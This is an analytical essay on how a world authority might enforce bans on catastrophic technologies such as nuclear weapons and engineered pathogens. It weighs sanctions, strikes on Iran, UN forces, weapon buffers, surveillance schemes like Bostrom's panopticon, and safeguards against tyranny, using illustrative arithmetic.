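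In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposed that all five recognised nuclear states freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be quick to announce, and satellites could check much of it, such as the number of missile silos. But it would keep China's arsenal at its present size relative to the others, so China would probably want American and Russian cuts first.

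## How a world authority could keep the means to enforce a ban

Inspectors in North Korea found evidence of cheating within months, but nobody stopped the programme in the following 13 years. A ban therefore needs an enforcer who remains able to end violations for as long as the ban lasts. The table compares four possible enforcers.

| Enforcer | What deters a violator | On the day of a violation | How it fails |
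|---|---|---|---|
| States acting for themselves | Sanctions, and the risk that a stronger state attacks | Governments consult, and some impose penalties | They disagree, tire of the cost or protect an ally |
| The authority's own conventional army | The prospect of troops occupying the plants | Troops move without waiting for national parliaments | The army is too weak, or its host traps it |
| An authority that keeps some of the banned weapons | The violator will not be the only holder and may face retaliation | The authority can answer a bomb with a bomb | Nobody believes the threat, or someone destroys or seizes the weapons |
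| One dominant power | Its superior forces | It can attack at once, if it wants to | It enforces selectively, loses interest or declines |

### Sanctions and the Iran deal

Present bans rely mostly on states for enforcement, and Iran is the longest test of what states can do. In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and sanctions followed. After 2011, American and European sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports, which helped bring its government to serious talks. But nine years passed between the Council's order and a full agreement, and in that time Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

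By then American officials estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months, not counting the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. They wanted the enrichment to take at least a year. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under the deal, Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg and stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

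The negotiators also limited how long a dispute could last, and few agreements have come so close on paper to satisfying the second inequality. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, the parties had at most 24 days to settle the matter. A complaint about a serious violation could go through about 35 days of talks before the 30-day countdown to renewed UN sanctions began. Even one after another, these periods would total 89 days, leaving about nine months of the year for sanctions or force to work.

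The United States left the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its main limits. President Trump objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, and he restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and reduced the inspectors' access. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this material, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. American military intelligence estimated that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for the first bomb, so the 89-day procedure had become useless.

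Sanctions therefore did produce an agreement, but the United States, which had the most power to punish Iran for cheating, could also punish it for complying. This weakens enforcement by states in cases well beyond Iran, because a government will give up a weapon in return for sanctions relief only if it expects the relief to last, and an American president could end it by signing an order.

### Preventive strikes

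On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American bombers hit Fordow and two other nuclear sites. The American raid came ten days after the board's decision, much faster than any UN procedure. But Israel and the United States had chosen to act without authority from the Security Council, and American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's government argued that it could not safely wait until Iran was building one.

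The raids did heavy damage. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by one to two years, though an early leaked assessment put the delay at months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. A strike can therefore lengthen both breakout time and the time needed to detect an attempt. If detection time grows more, the next attempt is more likely to succeed.

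The United States and Israel began a second, larger campaign on 28 February 2026, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The campaign did not settle the political question either, and in May the dispute over Iran caused the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference to fail.

Earlier strikes had mixed results. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq responded by expanding its secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors missed until 1991. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria, and as far as anyone knows Syria never tried to replace it. Bombing works best against a single plant that is hard to rebuild, in a country too weak or too busy to start again, and a technology that fits in ordinary laboratories does not depend on such a plant.

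### The army the UN never got

The founders of the United Nations planned to have members pledge forces in advance rather than to rely on volunteers. Under Article 43 of the Charter, all members promised to make troops, bases and rights of passage available to the Security Council, on terms they would settle in special agreements. The political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield recalls in his *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of papers on international forces that the drafters expected the great powers to supply the soldiers.

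A committee of military chiefs from the five permanent members reported on the details of a UN force in April 1947. The Americans suggested a force of about 20 divisions, and the Soviet Union suggested 12. The Soviet Union also wanted each of the five to contribute forces of the same size and type. The others wanted each to give what it had, because China, for instance, could not match the American navy. They also could not agree on where the troops would be stationed or how soon they would have to go home. The talks had stalled by the summer of 1948, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

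Success would have helped only against some violators, because each permanent member could have vetoed using the force against itself or a friend. Against a smaller country, though, troops promised in advance would have saved time. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council had no army to send. It authorised willing states to act, and they began their air campaign on 17 January 1991, five and a half months later. A prepared state could turn stolen bomb metal into components in a small fraction of that time.

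The UN improvised peacekeeping instead. Bloomfield notes that smaller countries, rather than the great powers, turned out to be the best available source of troops. The troops were mostly meant to patrol ceasefire lines rather than fight, but the Congo operation of the early 1960s still nearly bankrupted the UN. Such a force could not seize an enrichment plant that a government chose to defend.

### A world police force

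The most ambitious official plan for a world army came from the United States. On 25 September 1961 President Kennedy presented the UN with a programme called *Freedom from War*. Countries would disarm in three stages while a UN Peace Force grew, until no state could challenge it. Bloomfield traces the idea to a statement made early in 1960 by Christian Herter, Eisenhower's Secretary of State. He describes the plan as limited world government without the label, and suspects that its proposers did not fully understand what it involved.

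The Americans turned the programme into a draft treaty outline in 1962. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study written for the US disarmament agency, countries would have kept only the forces they needed for internal order. They would have given notice of major troop movements and accepted observers at ports, railway centres and air bases. The outline left open whether the Peace Force would have nuclear weapons.

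Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, had already worked out a more detailed scheme in their book *World Peace Through World Law*. They wanted a standing force of at least 200,000 volunteers. To prevent any country from capturing it, they limited each state to 3 per cent of the troops. The twelve most populous countries could not supply its top commanders or host its bases. Sohn suggested basing the force on islands such as Malta, Iceland, Madeira and Ceylon, and putting it under a committee of five or seven people, preferably from small nations.

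These rules would make a coup by one nation's soldiers difficult, since no country would have more than 6,000 in a force of 200,000. But the rules would also separate the army from nearly everything it needed. The 1965 study points out that a force meant to be stronger than any state must not depend on a state's factories and facilities, since that state could withhold them. The study also found no evidence that a committee could run a war or that small countries had enough experienced commanders.

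Troops based on Malta would be safe from a hostile host country, but they would have to fight their way into a large country to reach a forbidden plant. Thomas Schelling, an economist who strongly influenced American thinking about nuclear deterrence, suggested stationing the force inside the large industrial countries instead. The 1965 study described this as far more practical. Troops an hour's drive from a plant could occupy it before the host country finished a bomb. But the host could also surround them, cut off their supplies and hold them hostage, so they would need reinforcements spread across other countries, where no single host could trap them all.

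The force would also need to decide in advance what it would do. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling doubted that an ideal strategy for it could be found, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had so much difficulty devising their own. He observed that NATO could not openly plan for certain contingencies because its members found them too sensitive. A world authority would have even more trouble planning, because its most important war plans would be for fighting its own largest members, whose diplomats would sit on its council and whose officers might serve on its staff.

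Soldiers might also refuse to fight their own countrymen. Advocates of a world force sometimes cited the French Foreign Legion as proof that men of many nations would serve together. The 1965 study pointed out that the Legion had French senior officers, spoke French and obeyed the French government. Even so, the government had disbanded the Legion's paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared mutiny.

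*Toward Systemic Disarmament* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) proposes a more recent version of this idea, an International Peace Force together with binding disarmament in stages. The order of the steps causes the same difficulty as in 1946. Countries will not disarm until the force can protect them, but the force is too weak to protect them from one another while they remain armed.

### The race to rearm

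Schelling argued that if the plan succeeded and every state gave up its nuclear weapons, the danger would change and might get worse. People would still know how to make the weapons, and in a crisis each government would have to ask how quickly its rivals could rebuild them.

Thomas Schelling noted in "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that by the standards of 1944 the United States was close to total disarmament when the Second World War began. Almost none of the munitions it later used existed in September 1939. That delayed its part in the war but did not prevent it. In a disarmed world, he argued, a country would be safe only if it could rebuild its defences faster than an enemy could build the means to overcome them, and if the enemy knew this. If one side could rebuild even a few days sooner, it might win by going first. The slower side would know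 that too, and might attack with whatever it had left.

Schelling also rejected the idea of banning offensive weapons and keeping defensive ones. A country planning an attack has to worry about retaliation, so anything that protects it from retaliation helps it to attack.

He returned to the subject when abolition became popular again. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that hiding it would be risky only because someone might blow the whistle. Every responsible government would therefore have to assume that others had kept some. If a major war approached, they would all rush to build bombs. The first to succeed might use them on its rivals' laboratories, or demand under threat that the rivals let in inspectors to dismantle everything. He concluded that it would be "a nervous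 world", in which a dozen countries kept plans to rearm at very short notice, with targets already chosen.

He did mention a calmer possibility. Governments might agree during the crisis to rearm together up to a small, equal number of weapons, and use the disarmament inspectors to check compliance. They might also deter one another by making it known that they would respond immediately to any rearmament. The 1946 plan relied on the same principle in spreading plants among countries.

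Alex Bollfrass, then working on abolition at the Stimson Center, an American research institute, replied the same year in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009). He argues that Schelling overrates what a few bombs can do, because destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. A government would therefore gain less from rearming first, and have less reason to panic if a rival did. Bollfrass thinks only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. He adds that the great powers would never have disarmed without better relations and an arrangement for swift conventional action against cheats.

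Hiding a usable programme would also be harder than Schelling's example of bomb material in a refrigerator suggests. A government would want fences and guards to protect the material, and a team of specialists who practised their work. Inspectors with more access than they have today could look for all of these.

Bollfrass argues persuasively that three bombs could not defeat an army, but he is less persuasive about threats. A government facing those bombs might still give up a border province. He is more convincing when he argues that Schelling removed the weapons but kept today's rivalries, whereas states that had agreed to disarm would have settled many of their disputes first. However, relations can worsen again, and a permanent ban has to survive that. In 1991, few Western governments expected a war like the one Russia began in Ukraine in 2022.

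The swift conventional response also needs an enforcer, which was the original problem. If states act as the enforcer, the ten days of June 2025 are about the best they have managed, and that was against a country without nuclear weapons.

### A buffer of banned weapons

Bostrom mentions in passing that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal "as a buffer against any breakout attempt". This would remove much of the reason for a race to rearm, because the first state to do so could no longer hope to be the only nuclear power, even for a few weeks.

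*Arms Races and War Initiation*, which compares mathematical models of when states start wars, supports keeping some weapons in the world. In most of the models, cuts to moderate levels do not make war more likely and may make it less likely. But nearly complete disarmament is dangerous if a country's security depends on its ability to retaliate. A buffer would preserve that ability in one place while national arsenals went to zero.

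Clark and Sohn proposed a peace force that would normally have had no nuclear weapons. A separate UN body would have kept some, and the force could have used them only after the General Assembly found that a nuclear attack had occurred or was imminent and that no lesser response would be enough. In September 1962 Gromyko suggested a different safeguard, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each keep a small number of missiles until late in the disarmament process. That would have protected the superpowers against cheating but left them in charge of all other countries.

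In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in 2005, Schelling asked whether a world authority could make its threats believable. In the 1950s the United States had threatened massive nuclear retaliation for even limited aggression, and many people doubted it would do so. He thought an international force might face the same doubt. It might also be vulnerable to surprise attack, and might lack the collective resolve to make an awful decision when a state violated the ban a little at a time.

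If a government hid three bombs but used none of them, the authority would be very unlikely to destroy a city whose inhabitants had no part in the decision, and the government would know it. The authority could more credibly use its own bombs to deter the government from using the hidden ones while conventional troops occupied its plants. For this it would need an army as well as an arsenal. It would also need a rule that lets someone act quickly, but the General Assembly vote that Clark and Sohn proposed seems slow.

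### How many bombs, and where

An arsenal deters only if it would survive an attack. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in the late 1950s, warned against judging an arsenal by the number of weapons it holds before an attack. Few of ten bombs kept at ten sites would be likely to hit their targets, because each bomb must survive the attack, its crew must receive an order, and the aircraft or missile carrying it must reach the enemy and pass the defences.

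An invented example shows what this means for a world authority. A violator has secretly built six bombs. It knows where the authority keeps its own, because member states insist on inspecting the stores, and each of its bombs destroys one site and everything there. Half of the authority's surviving bombs then fail somewhere on the way. If the authority wants four to arrive on average, eight have to survive. With s sites, w bombs at each and b bombs in the violator's hands, it needs:

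(s − b) × w ≥ 8

The table gives the smallest arsenals that pass, for a violator with 6 bombs and for one that inspectors catch later, when it has 12.

| Bombs per site | Sites needed against 6 | Total bombs | Sites needed against 12 | Total bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 14 | 56 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 13 | 104 |

The number of sites matters more than the number of bombs. An attack that destroyed six sites could eliminate all 48 bombs of an authority that kept eight at each of six sites, but an authority with a single bomb at each of 14 sites would still have eight. The authority needs another site for every bomb that inspectors miss, and if it keeps eight bombs at each site, it also needs eight more bombs.

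If eight bombs survive and each has an even chance of arriving, four will arrive on average, but the chance that at least four arrive is only about 64 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the authority would need 13 surviving bombs, so it would have to start with 19 bombs at 19 sites.

Spreading the weapons so widely also raises the risk that a host government or the guards will seize one. If the chance of a seizure at each site were 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 30 per cent with seven sites and 61 per cent with nineteen. Each seizure would give the thief eight bombs in the seven-site arrangement but only one in the wider arrangement. In either case, the thief's breakout time would be close to zero, apart from any delay caused by locks on the weapons.

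Member states would want the authority to have a small arsenal so that it could not dominate them, but small arsenals are the easiest to destroy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considers a limit on missiles for two equal rivals, each of which wants 100 of its own to survive an attack. If an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, a side with 200 missiles is safe against about 200, a side with 400 is safe against 800, and a side with 800 is safe against 2,400. A higher limit can make a first strike harder, even though each side has more weapons.

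Precautions against misuse can have a similar effect. Clark and Sohn wanted one body to hold the warheads and another to hold the forces that might deliver them. Schelling (2009), writing about similar proposals for national arsenals, objected that separation gives an attacker more ways to succeed, since destroying the warhead, the missile or the road between them would be enough. Warheads under international inspection also cannot be kept in secret locations.

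Submarines would avoid several of these problems. They need no host country while they are at sea, and an enemy cannot easily find them. *The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm* explains that they also look less threatening because a country needs fewer missiles. To be sure that 500 vulnerable missiles survive an attack, a country must own several times that number, and it could use them all in a first strike. If it puts its missiles on submarines, it needs little more than 500. An authority with two or three submarines always at sea might deter a small violator with far fewer warheads than a land force would need. But the members would have to trust crews they could not watch.

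None of these arrangements would cope with a former superpower that had hidden 100 bombs. At one bomb per site, the authority would need 108 sites. A buffer therefore works only while inspectors are good enough to keep any secret arsenal small. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, assumed that some would escape a ban and rejected any disarmament that would give whoever kept them an extraordinary advantage. With that many weapons, a 1 per cent error in the accounts would have hidden about 500 bombs.

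### One dominant power

A single very strong state would avoid the problems of divided command. It already has an army, intelligence agencies, war plans and soldiers who obey it. It can act within days, as the raids on Iran showed.

But an authority that is able to enforce a ban may not do so. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In the spring of 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. They expected the North to retaliate against South Korea, whose capital is within range of its artillery, and chose to negotiate instead. The United States had no rival at the time, but a poor state without a tested bomb could still deter it by threatening an ally.

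A dominant power also decides for itself who counts as a violator. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq had already suspended, while Israel, India and Pakistan kept theirs. States that see a dominant power spare its friends may conclude that their safety depends on their alliances or on finishing a bomb quickly. The arrangement also lasts only as long as that power stays dominant. American power was near its height in the 1990s, but Russia and China openly refused to accept the sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025.

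No one can enforce the ban against the dominant power that enforces it, so the ban ends if that power decides it needs the technology itself. The world has lived with this exception for nuclear weapons since 1945, but even one exception is too many for a technology that could destroy everyone, including its owner.

### When the enforcer should not hold it

A buffer makes sense for nuclear weapons because they do nothing until someone uses them, their owner can choose the target, and a violator with a few bombs has reason to fear someone else's. If even one of these things is untrue of a technology, the authority gains much less by keeping it.

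A world authority would gain almost nothing by keeping some of the weapons it bans. It does not need nerve gas to punish a state that makes nerve gas, since conventional forces can do more damage to an army and can occupy the factory.

Smallpox virus is an example of a banned thing kept for defence. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and since the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have been allowed to keep the virus. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying these stocks, partly because researchers want live virus to test drugs and vaccines against a possible attack. The stocks deter nobody, and keeping them carries some risk. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in 1978 in a Birmingham building where a laboratory was studying the virus.

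A smallpox leak would be a disaster, but vaccination could probably contain it, whereas a leak of mirror bacteria might be impossible to contain. The authority could not deter a violator from releasing mirror bacteria by threatening to release its own, because a second release would hurt the authority's own members and add little to the violator's losses. Keeping a sample would only create another possible source of a leak. The same reasoning applies to any AI that its makers could not control, whoever owned it.

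An authority that bans such a technology has to enforce the ban by other means, such as restricting the ingredients, occupying laboratories with ordinary troops and developing defences that do not require making the technology itself. It must also act before a violator succeeds, because punishment afterwards protects nobody. False alarms become more likely because the enforcer has to attack on evidence of preparation, as Israel did in 2025.

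A conventional army may not be enough if the violator already has nuclear weapons. If Russia, China or the United States were building a black-ball technology, its government could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who came to close the laboratory. The authority would then need its own nuclear arsenal, or the nuclear powers would have to disarm first. Otherwise, it could enforce the ban on the roughly 185 countries without nuclear weapons but would have to persuade the nine that have them.

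## Whether the authority could be kept from abusing its power

An authority that could make Russia, China and the United States close a laboratory could make them do almost anything else. Whoever controlled its inspectors and troops could use them against political opponents, and no outside power would be left to intervene. Bostrom mentions such dangers only briefly because he considers them well known.

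### A government without rivals

In the *First Supplement* to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

Size has mattered less than Kant expected. India has more people today than the whole world had in 1795, and its voters have repeatedly removed governments. But Indians can compare their government with others, and some can move abroad. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that tyranny would last much longer if there were no other countries to compare with or move to.

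Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved, and the terror eased only under their successors. Caplan attributes this easing largely to the example of richer and freer countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but it would then fall so far behind that its rivals might one day remove it at little risk.

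A totalitarian world government would have no better or stronger country to compete with, so it could stagnate safely for centuries. Caplan adds that new technology might solve the problem of succession. Drugs that greatly extended life could let a dictator stay in office, and brain scans or genetic tests could keep doubters out of the ruling party.

Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure". Even if it were not totalitarian, it could do lasting harm if a harmful ideology or an interest group captured it, because the people in charge might never allow anyone to try an alternative that could prove better. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people can now escape ordinary bad policy by moving to another country, but could not do so under a world government.

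Caplan has few cases to generalise from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. Officials may also relax a tyranny for reasons unrelated to foreign countries. Stalin's successors had feared for their own lives under him, and the same fear could lead officials in a world government to relax its rule. Still, it is hard to see why having no rivals would make a tyranny shorter.

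A tyrannical authority might also be worse at preventing catastrophes. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Scientists under such an authority might hesitate to say that an approved technology was dangerous, and the authority would take longer to recognize the danger.

### Decay

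The authority could also fail by growing weak. Bostrom warns that a global institution would be further from ordinary people than a national government, so some might consider it less legitimate. It might also become slow and bureaucratic, or drift from the public interest. Governments that no longer respected it would stop sending money, troops and honest reports.

The collapse of a world authority could be as dangerous to a ban as its turning into a tyranny. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took back the nuclear weapons left in three other former Soviet republics. If a world authority broke up after states had handed over their armies and inspectors, there would be no obvious successor to take over its arsenal or its files on how to make the banned technology.

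### Lerner's case for many governments

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) argues that global governance is a poor answer to existential threats even if it never becomes tyrannical. Countries face different dangers and so want different things; moderate global warming, for example, might help farmers in Russia and Canada. Experts within one institution also tend to converge on one opinion, because superiors seldom reward dissent. Lerner prefers competing national governments that answer to their own voters, and cites the Moon landing as an achievement of national rivalry.

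He supports this with arithmetic. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. He expects fifty people in ten teams to do better than the same fifty in one team.

The calculation suits the search for a vaccine, where one success is enough. But a ban on a black-ball technology fails if even one country does not enforce it. If 190 countries each had a 99 per cent chance of enforcing the ban within their borders, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 15 per cent. Lerner's argument therefore supports having several independent groups look for dangers and develop defences, but not letting each country decide whether to allow the technology.

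Lerner also cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that politically accountable national bodies respond best to grave threats. But the project's purpose was to build the weapon, which makes it an odd model for a ban, and it was not very accountable. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president.

Lerner's warning about agreement among experts is stronger. A national regulator that bans a useful technology or permits a dangerous one makes that mistake in one country, but a world authority would make it everywhere. Lerner also counts tyranny as a catastrophic risk. He fears that officials who believed they were saving humanity would feel entitled to override anyone who objected.

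### A war over the founding

Founding the authority could start the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. A country that joined would give up much of its ability to resist, and could not easily get it back if its rivals later took control of the authority. The founders could promise to treat members fairly, but they could not bind the people who would run the authority thirty years later, a difficulty political scientists call a commitment problem. A government that expected to end up on the losing side might therefore prefer to fight while it still had an army.

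Similarly, seven southern states seceded from the United States in the winter of 1860–61, before Abraham Lincoln took office, although he had promised not to interfere with slavery in the states where it already existed. They seceded largely because they expected the federal government to turn against slavery eventually. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. A war between nuclear powers over control of a world government could kill far more.

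The danger would be much smaller if states joined voluntarily. Caplan expects any major move towards world government to be democratic, with regional unions forming and merging over a few centuries, much as the European Union grew out of a trading bloc. But a ban that had to wait for this would miss almost any deadline. Forming a world government faster would mean pressing the last holdouts to join, and if those included a nuclear power, the pressure could lead to war.

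### Watching individuals

A treaty agency can watch reactors and missile factories without watching everyone. That would not be enough if one person could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Threats of punishment do not stop people who are willing to die, so the police would have to notice the preparations and intervene.

The police would also have to succeed almost every time. Stopping 99 per cent of Bostrom's roughly 8,000 potential attackers would leave about 80. To have even odds of stopping all 8,000, the police would need a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

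Bostrom imagines a system that might do this, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the pictures and can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used.

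Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's population, that is about $1.2 trillion a year, less than half of world military spending. He does not predict that the cost will fall that far, but he says the system may soon be affordable and could even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

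The number of false alarms would matter as much as the price of the cameras. At five minutes per review, about 24,000 officers working each day could check every case if the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years. If it wrongly flagged each person once a week, checking every case would take about 12 million officers.

Some governments might imprison suspects in advance instead of relying on cameras. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

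Narrower measures would work against some dangers. Only people on a list of serious suspects might have to wear tags. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Inspectors could then watch the companies instead of the public. Like nuclear safeguards, this depends on scarcity, so it works only while the machines are hard to build.

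### A system kept on standby

Bostrom admits that a surveillance system built early and left mostly switched off would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". A future government could simply turn on the cameras, without having to persuade anyone to install them.

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually complete population register that recorded people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and historians count it among the reasons why about three quarters of Dutch Jews were killed, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. The officials who designed the register meant no harm, but Dutch law could not restrain the army that captured it.

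Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a reckless one begun in a panic. That could be true where a panic is likely. But he acknowledges that the careful project might also have hidden flaws, or encourage other governments to build systems without its protections. And if the danger never appeared, the world would have taken on the project's risks for nothing.

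### What safeguards cost in time

In the *First Supplement*, Kant also suggested how to restrain bad rulers. He thought that even a "race of devils" could live under law if they were intelligent and their constitution set their selfish aims against one another. Most proposed safeguards for a world authority follow this principle, but many also let someone delay the authority.

A narrow mandate is the simplest protection. Bostrom's argument does not require an authority that sets taxes or decides what people may say. States could go further and limit the authority to a single technology.

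The authority's power is easier to limit for some technologies than for others. An agency that controls uranium can leave most of life alone, but in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world it would have to control metal, glass and batteries. Caplan similarly predicts that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

A mandate for one technology also wouldn't cover the next one. States would have to negotiate a new agreement, and past bans took a median of six years and seven months from proposal to entry into force. They could save time by letting the authority temporarily pause any new technology while they decided whether to extend its mandate. This would briefly give the authority a little more power than a strictly limited mandate would.

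Divided control means that no official or government can use the surveillance system alone. Bostrom proposes that the system should work only with permission from several independent parties, and that each official should see only the information needed for a particular decision. In one version, 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymous recording, which would go to the authorities only if at least ten citizens thought it deserved investigation.

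In an invented example of the trade-off, seven independent bodies each hold a key to the system. Each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that the system stays off in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
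| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

Requiring four of the seven keys makes both errors rare, while requiring all seven gives every holder a veto. The delay can be short if the holders are always on duty. Launching an American land-based missile takes more than one officer, yet crews can do it within minutes. If the holders are governments that have to consult their parliaments, a decision could take months.

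The figures assume that the seven bodies decide independently. Lerner illustrates how this can go wrong with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had more than one seal in each joint of its booster rockets, but cold weather affected all the seals in the same way. If one great power controlled four of the seven bodies, or one panic frightened them all, the protection would largely disappear.

People whose consent is required can also become too willing to give it. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises intelligence surveillance rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Its defenders say officials had already withdrawn or corrected the weak ones. But its judges repeatedly approved a programme that collected records of millions of Americans' telephone calls. In 2015, an appeals court found that Congress had never authorised the programme.

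Expiry dates force the authority to ask for its powers to be renewed, so powers that people accepted in a crisis do not become permanent just because nobody acts. The dates do not slow the authority while its powers last, but they work only if the people asked to renew those powers are free to refuse. The 1933 law that let Hitler rule by decree was due to expire after four years, but by then his party held every seat in the German parliament, which renewed it.

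Expiry can also end a ban that is still needed. If states had to renew the ban every ten years and had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing each time, it would have only a 63 per cent chance of lasting a century. A government that wanted the technology could prepare while waiting for the ban to lapse. It would be safer to make the ban and routine inspections permanent and set an expiry date only for emergency powers, such as searches without a warrant or the use of the full surveillance system.

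### Deudney's union

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an alternative to both a world of unrestrained states and a world state. He calls it "negarchy", an arrangement in which the members of a union restrain one another and the central government. His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had limited powers divided among separate branches, and the states kept their own militias. In 1860 the regular army had about 16,000 soldiers in a country of 31 million people, so a president could not have used it to subdue the states.

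For the nuclear age, Deudney favours agreements among states to restrain one another's arsenals, rather than a world state with its own arsenal. A similar approach to surveillance would keep each country's recordings at home and let foreign inspectors check only that the system covered what it should. Nobody could then watch the whole world from one office, though a dictator could still use a national system against that country's people.

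In the early United States, the states' ability to refuse federal demands protected them from the central government, but it also weakened the country in an emergency. During the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command. When the states later disagreed about slavery, which some of them valued more than the union, the restraints failed and they fought the Civil War.

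A union that enforces a ban would face the same difficulty, because if its members kept enough force to resist a tyrannical authority, some could also resist a legitimate inspection. The union would work best if every government feared the technology in anyone's hands, since the others would then quickly help it against a violator. It would be least effective against a great power that believed it could use the technology safely, because such a power would have both a reason and the means to refuse.

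### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answers warnings about the dangers of government by pointing out that anarchy has dangers too. A fair test has to count both. Leaving aside its other costs and benefits, an authority is worth having only if:

C₀ − C₁ > w × (T₁ − T₀)

C₀ and C₁ are the chances of catastrophe without and with the authority, and T₀ and T₁ are the corresponding chances of lasting tyranny. The weight w is how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe, so w is 2 if tyranny is twice as bad.

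The table applies the test to two invented cases over the next century, treating tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad.

| | Serious danger, strong safeguards | Smaller danger, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without the authority | 10% | 3% |
| Catastrophe with the authority | 4% | 2% |
| **Fall in the chance of catastrophe** | **6 points** | **1 point** |
| Tyranny without the authority | 1% | 1% |
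| Tyranny with the authority | 3% | 5% |
| **Rise in the chance of tyranny** | **2 points** | **4 points** |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

In the first case, the authority is worth having if tyranny is less than three times as bad as the catastrophe, but in the second, only if tyranny is less than a quarter as bad.

How heavily the risk of tyranny should weigh against the risk of devastation depends largely on how long each would last. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, and the survivors might recover from that within a few generations. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years could well be worse. Most people would probably consider extinction worse than either, but Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

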